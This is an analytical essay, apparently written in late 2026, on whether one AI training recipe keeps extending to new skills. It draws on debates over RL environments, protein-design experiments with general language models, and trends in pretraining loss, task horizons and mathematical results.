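The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees the building of RL environments as a reason to expect slower progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) is puzzled by people who expect human-like AI within a few years and are also enthusiastic about RL environments for browsers and spreadsheets. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use at work. He argues that teaching models these skills in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-like AI isn't close if they won't.

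Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks this reply overlooks why employers value people. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a separate training process for every such task would cost more than it saved. Most jobs contain many small tasks like this, which change from day to day.

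Developers may train models in specific skills because teaching a skill once and copying it is more efficient than having every user's model learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Others say that developers only need enough RL to create an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how models can learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century. An automated researcher also wouldn't need training in making PowerPoint slides, so Patel takes such training as a sign that developers expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

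That inference is weaker than the macrophage example. A company could expect models to learn on the job in five years and still teach them spreadsheets now, because customers will pay for that skill. Buying that training now is therefore weak evidence of what the company expects in the long term. But it shows that today's models need the training, or at least that the training improves them enough to be worth buying.

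Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) took a more optimistic view six months earlier in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They agree with Patel that skills from current RL generalise poorly, but they expect RL training on thousands of varied environments to let models attempt new tasks without further training, as training on varied text did for GPT-3.

By one estimate, reinforcement learning on the scale of the largest pretraining runs would need tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person around six years of non-stop work at five minutes each.

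To get that many training tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which a model recreates an existing piece of software from a detailed description. The original program provides the correct behaviour, so software already on the internet could serve as training material, as ordinary text does in pretraining. They admit that writing thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that a model trained this way might be an excellent programmer but a poor manager.

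Patel and Mechanize agree that RL in 2025 was narrow. They disagree about whether it will stay narrow once training is varied enough, and the evidence so far is mixed.

One result in Mechanize's favour comes from Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), who used RL to train an open model in a simulated customer-support department. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, they report that its success rate on new tasks in the same department rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The paper also reports gains of 7.4% on an outside test of retail customer service and 4.5% on one that involves calling several software functions at once. Training in one environment thus improved performance in others, but retail service closely resembles customer support, and Surge, which sells such environments, supplied this one.

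Microsoft AI found that training its model on science and mathematics problems also improved its software engineering and tool use, but training on those skills did not improve its science and mathematics. An environment seller, however, told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well. Microsoft AI's observation deserves more weight because its team trained the model itself, though the team reports it only in a brief remark.

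In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly add more tasks under the same rules, which leaves agents prone to failure when an interface or its rules change. They agree with Patel about present models and with Mechanize about the remedy, which is a greater variety of environments. Theirs is a position paper, and they argue for this remedy more than they test it.

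These results don't show how transfer grows with the number of environments. A developer could train copies of one model on ten, a hundred and a thousand environments, using the same amount of compute for each, and test them all in unfamiliar workplaces. If success kept rising, that would support the comparison with GPT-3. If it soon levelled off, developers would have to keep building environments for each new kind of work. The macrophage task would also be a good test. Barnett and colleagues expect widely trained models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, so such a model should be able to learn one laboratory's slides from a few labelled examples and some corrections.

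### The human work behind each new skill

The fairest way to compare RL training with expert systems is by how much human work each added skill requires. A MYCIN rule about infections didn't help with configuring a computer. Practice on an RL task can improve other skills too, as the transfer experiments found. But a developer can't be sure in advance how far the benefit will spread, and a task becomes less useful as the model learns to solve it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

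Expert-system companies could reuse the inference engine but not the costly rules. Microsoft AI can reuse its RL method, its system for running software safely and its pipeline for pull requests. It can also transfer much of what one model has learned to the next. When a better pretrained model became available, the team trained it on about a million successful attempts from earlier RL runs and continued RL from there.

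Models now do part of the work as well. Microsoft AI used an agent to build 265,617 software environments. Paying $200 for each, the bottom of the usual price range for a task, would have cost about $53 million, though the agent's computing also cost money. Automation works less well where no reliable test already exists. A researcher at one AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites, and that many of the resulting environments are useless.

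Mercor says that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. But Mercor's experts are mostly contractors, and "salaries" may cover only its employees, in which case the comparison leaves out most of the human labour. The figure is therefore probably not strong evidence that machines have taken over the work.

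The most important part of the comparison is whether the human work per skill is falling, and no public figures show whether it is. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody has an obvious interest in saying so, but Mercor's revenue suggests that developers are buying more. The cost per skill could still fall while total spending rises. A developer that doubled its spending and added four times as many skills of the same quality would have halved the cost of each. Only developers' records of expert hours per skill could show whether this is happening.

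If skills did not transfer at all, developers would have to train models for each work task separately. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a list of 18,797 work tasks in 923 American occupations, and finds that the 29 benchmarks it examined cover only 924 of those tasks. As a rough calculation, if each work task needed its own 100 RL tasks at $1,000 each, the total would be about $1.9 billion, or around 5% of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year, plus the cost of the environments. If each needed 1,000 RL tasks, the total would be $19 billion before environments.

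So a rich developer might be able to pay for a very long list of skills one by one, which no expert-system company could have done. But money alone would not be enough, because many of the tasks are physical and others can't be scored reliably. The list also leaves out work as specific as recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides.

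## Does the recipe reach fields far from everyday text?

Much scientific data, such as the appearance of macrophages on one laboratory's slides, has never been put into words, which makes it a hard test for a recipe that starts with predicting text. Protein science is the most informative case, because specialist models trained for that one field led it for years. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

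A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, each with a one-letter abbreviation, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the string is called *structure prediction*. In *protein design*, a designer starts with a job for the protein to do, and must find a suitable shape and then a string that will fold into it. A common job is to stick to a particular target protein, and a designed protein that does this is called a *binder*.

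A language model could become useful in a field like this by any of three routes:

- **General training.** The model gets the skill from ordinary text and code, including what people have written about proteins, and from general practice at reasoning.
- **Added data.** Developers put the field's own data, such as protein sequences, into the training, often with the same next-token loss.
- **Tool use.** The model runs specialist programs that other people built, and contributes the planning and checking.

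A forecaster should care which route produced a binder, even if the customer may not. General training needs no extra work for each field, so its success is the best evidence that the recipe reaches far. Adding data works only in fields where the data exist, and tool use works only where somebody has already solved much of the problem.

### Designing shapes with reasoning and code

The best candidate for a skill produced by general training is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026. OpenAI gave its models no specialist biology program for the design step, so they had to work with reasoning and general-purpose code.

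One target was IL-7Rα, part of a receptor in the immune system. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the model first proposed ways the new protein might touch the target. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this contact. A user can also give instructions in plain language, such as how many coils the protein should have or which amino acid on the target it should cover. Specialist design models do not offer this kind of control.

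The protein company Onava then made and tested GPT-6.2's designs for five targets. Of 322 small proteins, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. These successes were spread unevenly across the targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 binders for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA.

GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes of these proteins, though. Specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing. General training may therefore explain the shapes, but the proteins that Onava tested also depended on the specialist models.

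In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself. It redesigned the loops that six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody fragment, use to grip their target. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound. It also rewrote fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 still bound. These rates are much higher, but the task was easier in that the model started from proteins that already worked. It changed some proteins more than others. For three targets, the typical new sequence differed from the original binder by 50%, 43% and 15%.

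OpenAI also ran 14 kinds of task entirely on computers, and its models did well on several where specialists had led:

| Task | OpenAI's result | Specialist's result |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment (MotifBench) | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fit a small molecule into a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

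The MotifBench figure comes from an internal research model, while GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion, a widely used program for generating protein shapes. The 93% is GPT-6.2's own score, but OpenAI acknowledges that memorization may have helped on some of the benchmarks, and a model that has memorized a published structure has less to work out. GPT-6.2 also ranked mutations by their effect on stability better than the older GPT-5.6, scoring 0.57 against 0.41. Predicting a whole structure from its sequence remained a weakness, with the specialists still ahead.

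### What a hit rate measures

RFdiffusion's original paper reported that 19% of its tested binders worked, which makes a 10.9% hit rate look poor. OpenAI replies that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly designers screen candidates before testing them, and on what they count as binding.

Screening can raise the hit rate a lot without improving the designs a program produces. Suppose a program produces 1,000 designs, of which 50 would bind. Testing a random sample would give a hit rate of about 5%. If a screening model keeps 80% of the good designs and only 10% of the bad ones, 40 good designs and 95 bad ones remain, and the hit rate rises to 40/135, or about 30%.

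OpenAI's reply is therefore fair, but it also weakens OpenAI's result. If a stricter screen could have raised the 10.9%, the screen OpenAI used, which relied on specialist models, may account for much of that figure. 凤凰网 concludes that the claim that no specialist biology model is needed holds only for the first half of the process. An experimenter could measure GPT-6.2's contribution by putting random shapes, RFdiffusion's shapes and GPT-6.2's shapes through the same sequence model and the same screen, then comparing how many of each kind bind.

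### The next amino acid

Even the shapes count as a product of general training only if OpenAI did not train its models on large amounts of protein data. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but a biologist can test a model for signs of protein data. Tu (2026) did this in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* by using the pretraining objective, predicting what comes next. A protein can be written as a string of letters, so a model can be asked to predict the next letter.

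Tu chose 668 proteins from bacteria and similar microbes, in 167 families of unknown function. Each family had at most three papers about it and no solved structure. Well-known proteins would not work for this test, because papers print their sequences and most leading models can reproduce them from memory. Tu cut each protein at five points, gave the model the sequence before each cut, and scored the next amino acid it produced.

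Tu then repeated the test on a copy of each protein with its letters shuffled. A model that has learned only which letters are common will do equally well on both. The difference in accuracy therefore measures how much the model has learned about the order of amino acids in real proteins. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones, a difference of about 45 points.

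| Model | Real minus shuffled (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein specialist) | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (protein specialist) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.9 |

The skill appeared between two consecutive versions of Claude and grew quickly afterwards. If it came from general ability, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon should have it too, since they are close to Claude in most other respects, but they show almost none of it. Tu infers that Anthropic trained its recent models on protein sequences in bulk.

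Two further checks support this. Claude did better on protein families with more known members, as specialist protein models do. This held even for families with no papers about them, which Claude cannot have learned from articles. Tu and a colleague also collected 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training had ended, and that had no close relative among older proteins. The latest Claude models could still predict them, so the models must have learned patterns that many proteins share, not just memorized individual sequences. But "no close relative" here means that less than half of the sequence matched any earlier protein, and two proteins can be distantly related even when far less of their sequence matches.

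The clearest case of added data is also impressive, because Fable 5.2 beat every open specialist Tu tried at the task they were trained for. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, it used no new algorithm for proteins, and the same model also writes software and drafts contracts. ESM-2, an older specialist, reached only 34.6 points even with its usual advantage of seeing the amino acids on both sides of a gap.

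The same test is less conclusive for GPT. It makes large-scale training on sequences an unlikely explanation of OpenAI's results, which leaves general training as the leading one. But the test would not detect training on protein shapes or in an RL environment for protein design, and OpenAI may have used either. Tu also cites work in which GPT-6 Astra ranked variants of the protein SOD1 as well as ESM-2 did. SOD1 is heavily studied, so a model could have learned a lot about it from the literature. If that is the source of GPT's skill, it should be weaker on proteins that nobody has written about, and Tu's 668 would be a good way to test this.

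### Putting proteins into the model

Adding protein data to a language model predates the Claude results. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a small model trained on protein sequences and information about their evolution and function. Larger models trained on more data improved by predictable amounts, as language models do on text. This is some evidence that scaling laws extend beyond human writing, although OpenAI warned that better scores on computer-based tests are often poor predictors of whether a protein will work in a laboratory.

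*AMix-2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, represents words and amino acids as tokens in one shared vocabulary, so a single model can both answer questions about proteins and write new protein sequences. Sequences suit this approach unusually well because they are already strings. Protein shapes are harder because a developer has to express the positions of thousands of atoms in a form a language model can produce.

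A startup called SimpleX tried this with Tetra-1, released in preview on 10 November 2026. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) describes Tetra-1 as alternating between reasoning in words and generating pieces of protein structure within one chain of thought. The argument for this design is that a language model loses information when it calls a separate program such as AlphaFold, because the program works with individual atoms but the model has to reason from a compressed account of the result. According to 机器之心, Tetra-1 outperformed AlphaFold 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 on proteins unlike any with a known structure, and on complexes of several molecules.

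If that advantage persists in wider use, it favours adding data over using tools, at least where fine detail matters. It would also be modest evidence against the idea that one recipe is enough. Anthropic could have added protein sequences to its training text much as it adds a new collection of books, but SimpleX had to design a way of representing structure, which is useless for law or chess. In that respect, Tetra-1 is between a general model and a specialist one.

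### Folding with and without a library

A skill that comes from added data may be largely memorization. Zheng and colleagues tested this for protein structure prediction in *Dream-Folding-Bench* (December 2026). They gave 12 AI agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the amino-acid sequences from CASP16, a recent round of the field's regular prediction contest, and asked for the position of every atom. The agents could write code but could not use any other neural network, which ruled out AlphaFold.

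The scores use a measure called GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted shape over the true one and counts how many amino acids end up close to where they should be:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4,

where P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If the four percentages were 10, 20, 40 and 70, the score would be 35. A perfect prediction scores 100.

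Each agent worked under an open-book condition, where it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and a closed-book condition, where it could not. Claude Fable 5.2 did best in both, but its average score fell by more than half without the databases, from 56.9 to 24.1.

In the open-book results, agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when a database held the structure of a close relative, which could serve as a template. When a search found no template, they averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score. AlphaFold 3 also learned from known structures, but it evidently makes better use of them for unfamiliar proteins.

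Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have badly underestimated what coding agents can do with proteins. This has some merit, since nobody built these agents to fold proteins and they had to write their own methods within a fixed time. But another finding in the paper suggests that more time would help them less than it helps in mathematics, because an agent gains little from extra attempts if it can't tell which are better. The agents could estimate how good a predicted shape was with Rosetta, a standard modelling program, or with the traditional equations for the forces between atoms. Using these estimates to choose the better of two attempts was hardly more accurate than a coin toss.

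In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, also published in December 2026, Ouyang objects to talk of general models replacing AlphaFold. Ouyang grants that leading models now beat the best automated methods from the early CASP contests under the same conditions, but doubts that they do so by reasoning. Some months earlier, Ouyang had tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could fold a protein as a human expert would, by reasoning from the sequence, and had checked its written reasoning for signs that it was recalling the answer. Ouyang concluded that the models rely on recall.

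Recall and reasoning overlap here. A model that has learned the patterns of many protein families can say something useful about a new protein, as Tu's 56 new ones show, and human experts also work from remembered examples. For a forecaster, the distinction matters mainly for proteins unlike those already known. Reasoning from chemistry and physics should still work on them, whereas recall of patterns should get worse as the known relatives become more distant. The closed-book scores and the missing templates both fit recall better. As far as these tests can measure, general training has not taught the models enough physics to work without records of known proteins.

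### Running the specialists' programs

Anthropic's own protein experiment relied openly on specialist tools. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes how two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran campaigns lasting one or two days to design binders for 16 targets. People chose the targets, provided cloud computing and ordered the laboratory tests. They made none of the design decisions. In each campaign, Claude went through roughly these steps:

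1. Research the target and choose which part of its surface to aim for.
2. Install published design programs and generate many candidate shapes.
3. Use another program to find amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes.
4. Discard candidates that duplicate one another or resemble known proteins.
5. Score the rest with programs that predict how the two proteins will sit together, and improve the best ones.
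6. Deliver 30 ranked designs for each target.

One target clumped together in the tests and gave no usable result. Two independent laboratories measured 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets and found that 354 of them (27%) bound, including at least one for 14 of the targets. Of the designs Claude had ranked first, 49% bound. For a target called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. Claude's best RBX1 design bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner.

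Specialist programs did nearly all the protein-specific work. Ten generators, including RFdiffusion and its successor, produced the shapes, and a single program, SolubleMPNN, generated 1,133 of the sequences. The final screen combined three structure predictors and was strong. On an earlier collection of 3,532 designs, only 11% of which bound, its ranking scored about 0.65, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one roughly 0.1.

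Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude coordinated programs protein designers already use every day and had not suddenly learned protein physics, so the headlines got the result almost backwards. On this account, the new part was that a person without a protein designer's training could now start such a campaign in plain language. Tu's test fits this reading. Opus 4.8, which ran one of the two large campaigns, had scored only 7.7 points at predicting amino acids, far below the specialists, yet 22.6% of its designs in that campaign bound.

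The instructions also contained a good deal of human expertise. Every agent worked from the same prompt of about 16,000 words. About a third of it was scientific guidance on which tools to use and how to choose among designs. The rest explained how to manage a budget, divide work among agents and check results. Anthropic revised those parts over several trial campaigns until they worked reliably. Anthropic also supplied a library of papers on the tools and on earlier design competitions.

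This prompt is in some ways an expert system written in prose, but it took far less effort to write than a rule base did, and it covered every target. People identified each new target by little more than its name and a database entry, whereas the General Problem Solver needed new routines for each new subject. For the same models to design a battery material, for example, somebody would have to rewrite the scientific third of the prompt, but much of the rest could stay.

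The budget also affected the hit rate. The two large campaigns each had a computing budget of $50,000 for 14 targets, or about $3,600 per target. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 26.7% in its large campaign and 35.1% when it had $10,000 and a full day for each target. These comparisons don't show how much Claude's judgement added to the programs. A natural way to measure this would be to compare the results with those of a fixed script that ran the same tools on the same budget.

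Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that tested the designs, expects this division of labour to last. It describes a future system in which a general model plans, specialist models design and predict, and automated laboratories take measurements. If AI spreads through science this way, what a general model can do in each field will depend heavily on the tools that specialists have built there.

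### Fields with smaller archives

Protein science is far from everyday text, but biologists have spent decades putting sequences and structures into public databases in standard formats, and many of the specialist programs are free. Developers could use all three routes there, while in most fields at least one is unavailable.

Tu's results give a rough idea of what happens when data run low, because protein families vary widely in size. To cover a wider range, Tu added 90 small families, some with as few as 20 known members, to the original 167, some of which had more than 10,000. Claude's advantage on real sequences grew with family size. The model, the objective and the kind of data stayed the same, so the amount of data is the most likely reason. The same may be true of whole fields, although a small protein family can still benefit from what the model has learned about larger ones, and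 a small field may have no larger, similar fields to help in this way.

Robotics has the opposite problem from protein science. There is plenty of text about how to stack blocks, but it doesn't record the forces on a robot's joints, so Gato had to learn from recordings of specialist agents.

Collecting more data is slow wherever each example requires an experiment. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that AI's recent discoveries have come mostly in areas such as mathematics, where checking a result is relatively quick. Horsman estimates that laboratory tests of the binders cost over $100,000, or at least about $76 per design. At that rate, scoring 128 attempts at a single problem, as many as Microsoft AI's model could make, would cost nearly $10,000. A developer can avoid this expense by having a program predict the experiment's result, but only if the field already has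 enough measurements to build a good predictor.

The biologist with the macrophage slides has no large archive of the laboratory's images to add to the training data, and perhaps no program made for the way the laboratory prepares its slides. A general model would have to rely on what it learned elsewhere and a few labelled examples. The protein results offer limited encouragement that this would work. GPT-6.2's designs suggest that reasoning and code can produce something useful in a field that used to require specialists. But specialist models finished the from-scratch designs that Onava tested, and the best folding agent's score fell by more than half without its databases.

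## Will the same recipe keep producing progress?

The recipe argument works only if whatever produced a language model's existing skills keeps producing new ones. AI's very rapid progress in 2026 seems to support this, but a forecaster also needs to know what caused the progress and whether anything could stop it in many fields at once.

### The record in 2026

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, on mostly software tasks. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in just under two years.

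Horizons in everyday work may be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. However, four months is a short period, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

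In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026): the next-token loss of OpenAI's pretrained models on a fixed sample of the company's code that the models had not trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right next token a 37% chance, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

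In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of the computing power. OpenAI expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new pace and nearly three years at the old one.

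The new pace may not last. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, much of the sudden fall came from catching up, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

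The size of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the figures would understate earlier progress and exaggerate the acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact, and the improvement in 2026 is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

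The most dramatic results are in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

One batch of results from OpenAI in October also shows how often such attempts fail. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems from most broad areas of mathematics and released results on 372 of them. The model completely solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The cost was very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples.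 The range of areas favours the view that one general process produced the skill, although all the problems are in mathematics.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

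Simon and Minsky made the opposite mistake and expected too much, so the record of AI forecasting no longer shows a general tendency to overestimate progress. But forecasts over 18 months mainly test whether a trend has continued, so Todd's scores would be the same even if progress were going to stall in 2029.

### What developers have added since 2020

GPT-3's developers pretrained a model and let users write prompts for it. Developers have since changed the procedure in four main ways:

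- They have scaled up pretraining, with far more computing and data.
- They have trained models to follow instructions, using example answers and human ratings. This became standard after 2022.
- They have used RL to improve long written reasoning, which produced the first "reasoning models" in 2024.
- They have let models work as agents that use tools, and more recently as teams of agents that divide up a problem.

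In Pachocki's view, most of modern AI's techniques for particular abilities harness the intelligence that comes from one simple and stable process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the work similarly. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. On this view, the additions to pretraining improve one recipe, and a better pretrained model makes all of them more useful.

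The rival view is that AI has advanced through separate breakthroughs, and that nobody can be sure of the next one. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders, made a version of this case in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. They said AI had gained a few major abilities over the previous decade, including playing complex games, using language fluently, and then advanced reasoning in mathematics and programming. Each came with a roughly thousandfold increase in computing power. They thought AI would need several more such advances to match people at everything, and that computing power could not keep growing so fast for long.

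AI forecasts depend heavily on how many breakthroughs are still needed. Suppose each has an independent 0.8 chance of arriving within ten years. The chance that every needed breakthrough arrives in that time is 0.8 if there is one, but 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, if there are four.

OpenAI's figures give this view some support. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from RL. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If RL on reasoning had not worked, those years might have looked like a plateau.

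Speed-ups at two companies fit the same pattern. In a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on a general capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. At both companies, progress was fairly steady before and after the change. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from adding large-scale RL on reasoning, which Anthropic did later.

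If so, one addition produced years of faster progress at two companies, and progress may be less fragile than it would be if it depended on separate breakthroughs. Teams of agents also seem less essential than the other additions. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but Leech and colleagues calculate that the October results used far too little computing for teams of that size.

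RL on reasoning was a real breakthrough, and it improved a pretrained model in several fields at once, so the two views overlap more than they seem to. Early AI researchers needed a separate breakthrough for each field, whereas since 2020 they have needed successive breakthroughs in one shared procedure. A shared recipe is therefore a good reason to expect the next improvement to spread across fields, but a much weaker reason to expect it by a particular date.

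The spread of gains across skills also has limits. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures it examined. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused RL on that situation. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it could have missed a change.

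### Running out of human text

Pretraining needs text, and in the scaling-law formula a larger model can't remove the loss caused by limited data. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Text runs short much earlier in some fields, such as mathematics, where Microsoft AI had to train its model on the available text several times.

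So far, the shortage has not visibly slowed the leading developers. OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, when the estimate suggests supplies could begin to run out. Models can also write text for training other models, and they can help produce the problems and ways to check answers that RL requires. But OpenAI measured its loss on code, which is unusually easy to generate and test. A low loss on code is little evidence about a field such as nursing, where much of what people know is not in any public text.

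Running out of text is the clearest example of a problem that would affect every skill at once because they share a training recipe. It would slow pretraining for all of them, but RL could keep improving skills where a computer can check the answer.

### Learning from fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He thought that scaling had driven progress for years but that new research ideas would now matter more.

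By a rough calculation, someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in 20 years. Microsoft AI's model trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, about 200,000 times as many. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and they inherit brains shaped by evolution. But even after a very large correction for these differences, people would still learn far more than the model from each sentence.

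Developers can partly make up for this by training a skill once and then copying the model. Pretrained models can also improve with very little further training. Rahman and colleagues improved performance using only eight problems, though the ability was probably already there.

Poor learning efficiency would therefore not stop progress in programming or mathematics, where developers can produce almost unlimited examples. It would hold AI back where examples are scarce or expensive, such as one laboratory's slides or the results of slow experiments. The loss figures could show whether models are becoming more efficient, but Pachocki's chart plots them against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against the computing used in training, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. Plotting them against the amount of training text would be even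 more useful for assessing Sutskever's point.

### Learning after release

A person in a new job improves over months, but developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it. The model can use what it reads during a task, then starts the next task with the same weights, plus any notes someone has kept for it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people can't make it keep learning as they do. Readers debated this argument in the comments on a July 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. One reader took Byrnes to mean that developers have to train a model as a continual learner from the start, and can't produce one by adding RL to an imitator. Another replied that the model mainly needs a different design, and quoted Byrnes as saying that his argument doesn't cover changes to post-training, although he doubts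 those would work either.

Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", made a related criticism in an interview with Patel in September 2025. He argued that language models learn what people would say, when they should learn from what happens after they act. RL on reasoning partly addresses this criticism, since the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But that learning happens before release, on tasks a developer chose.

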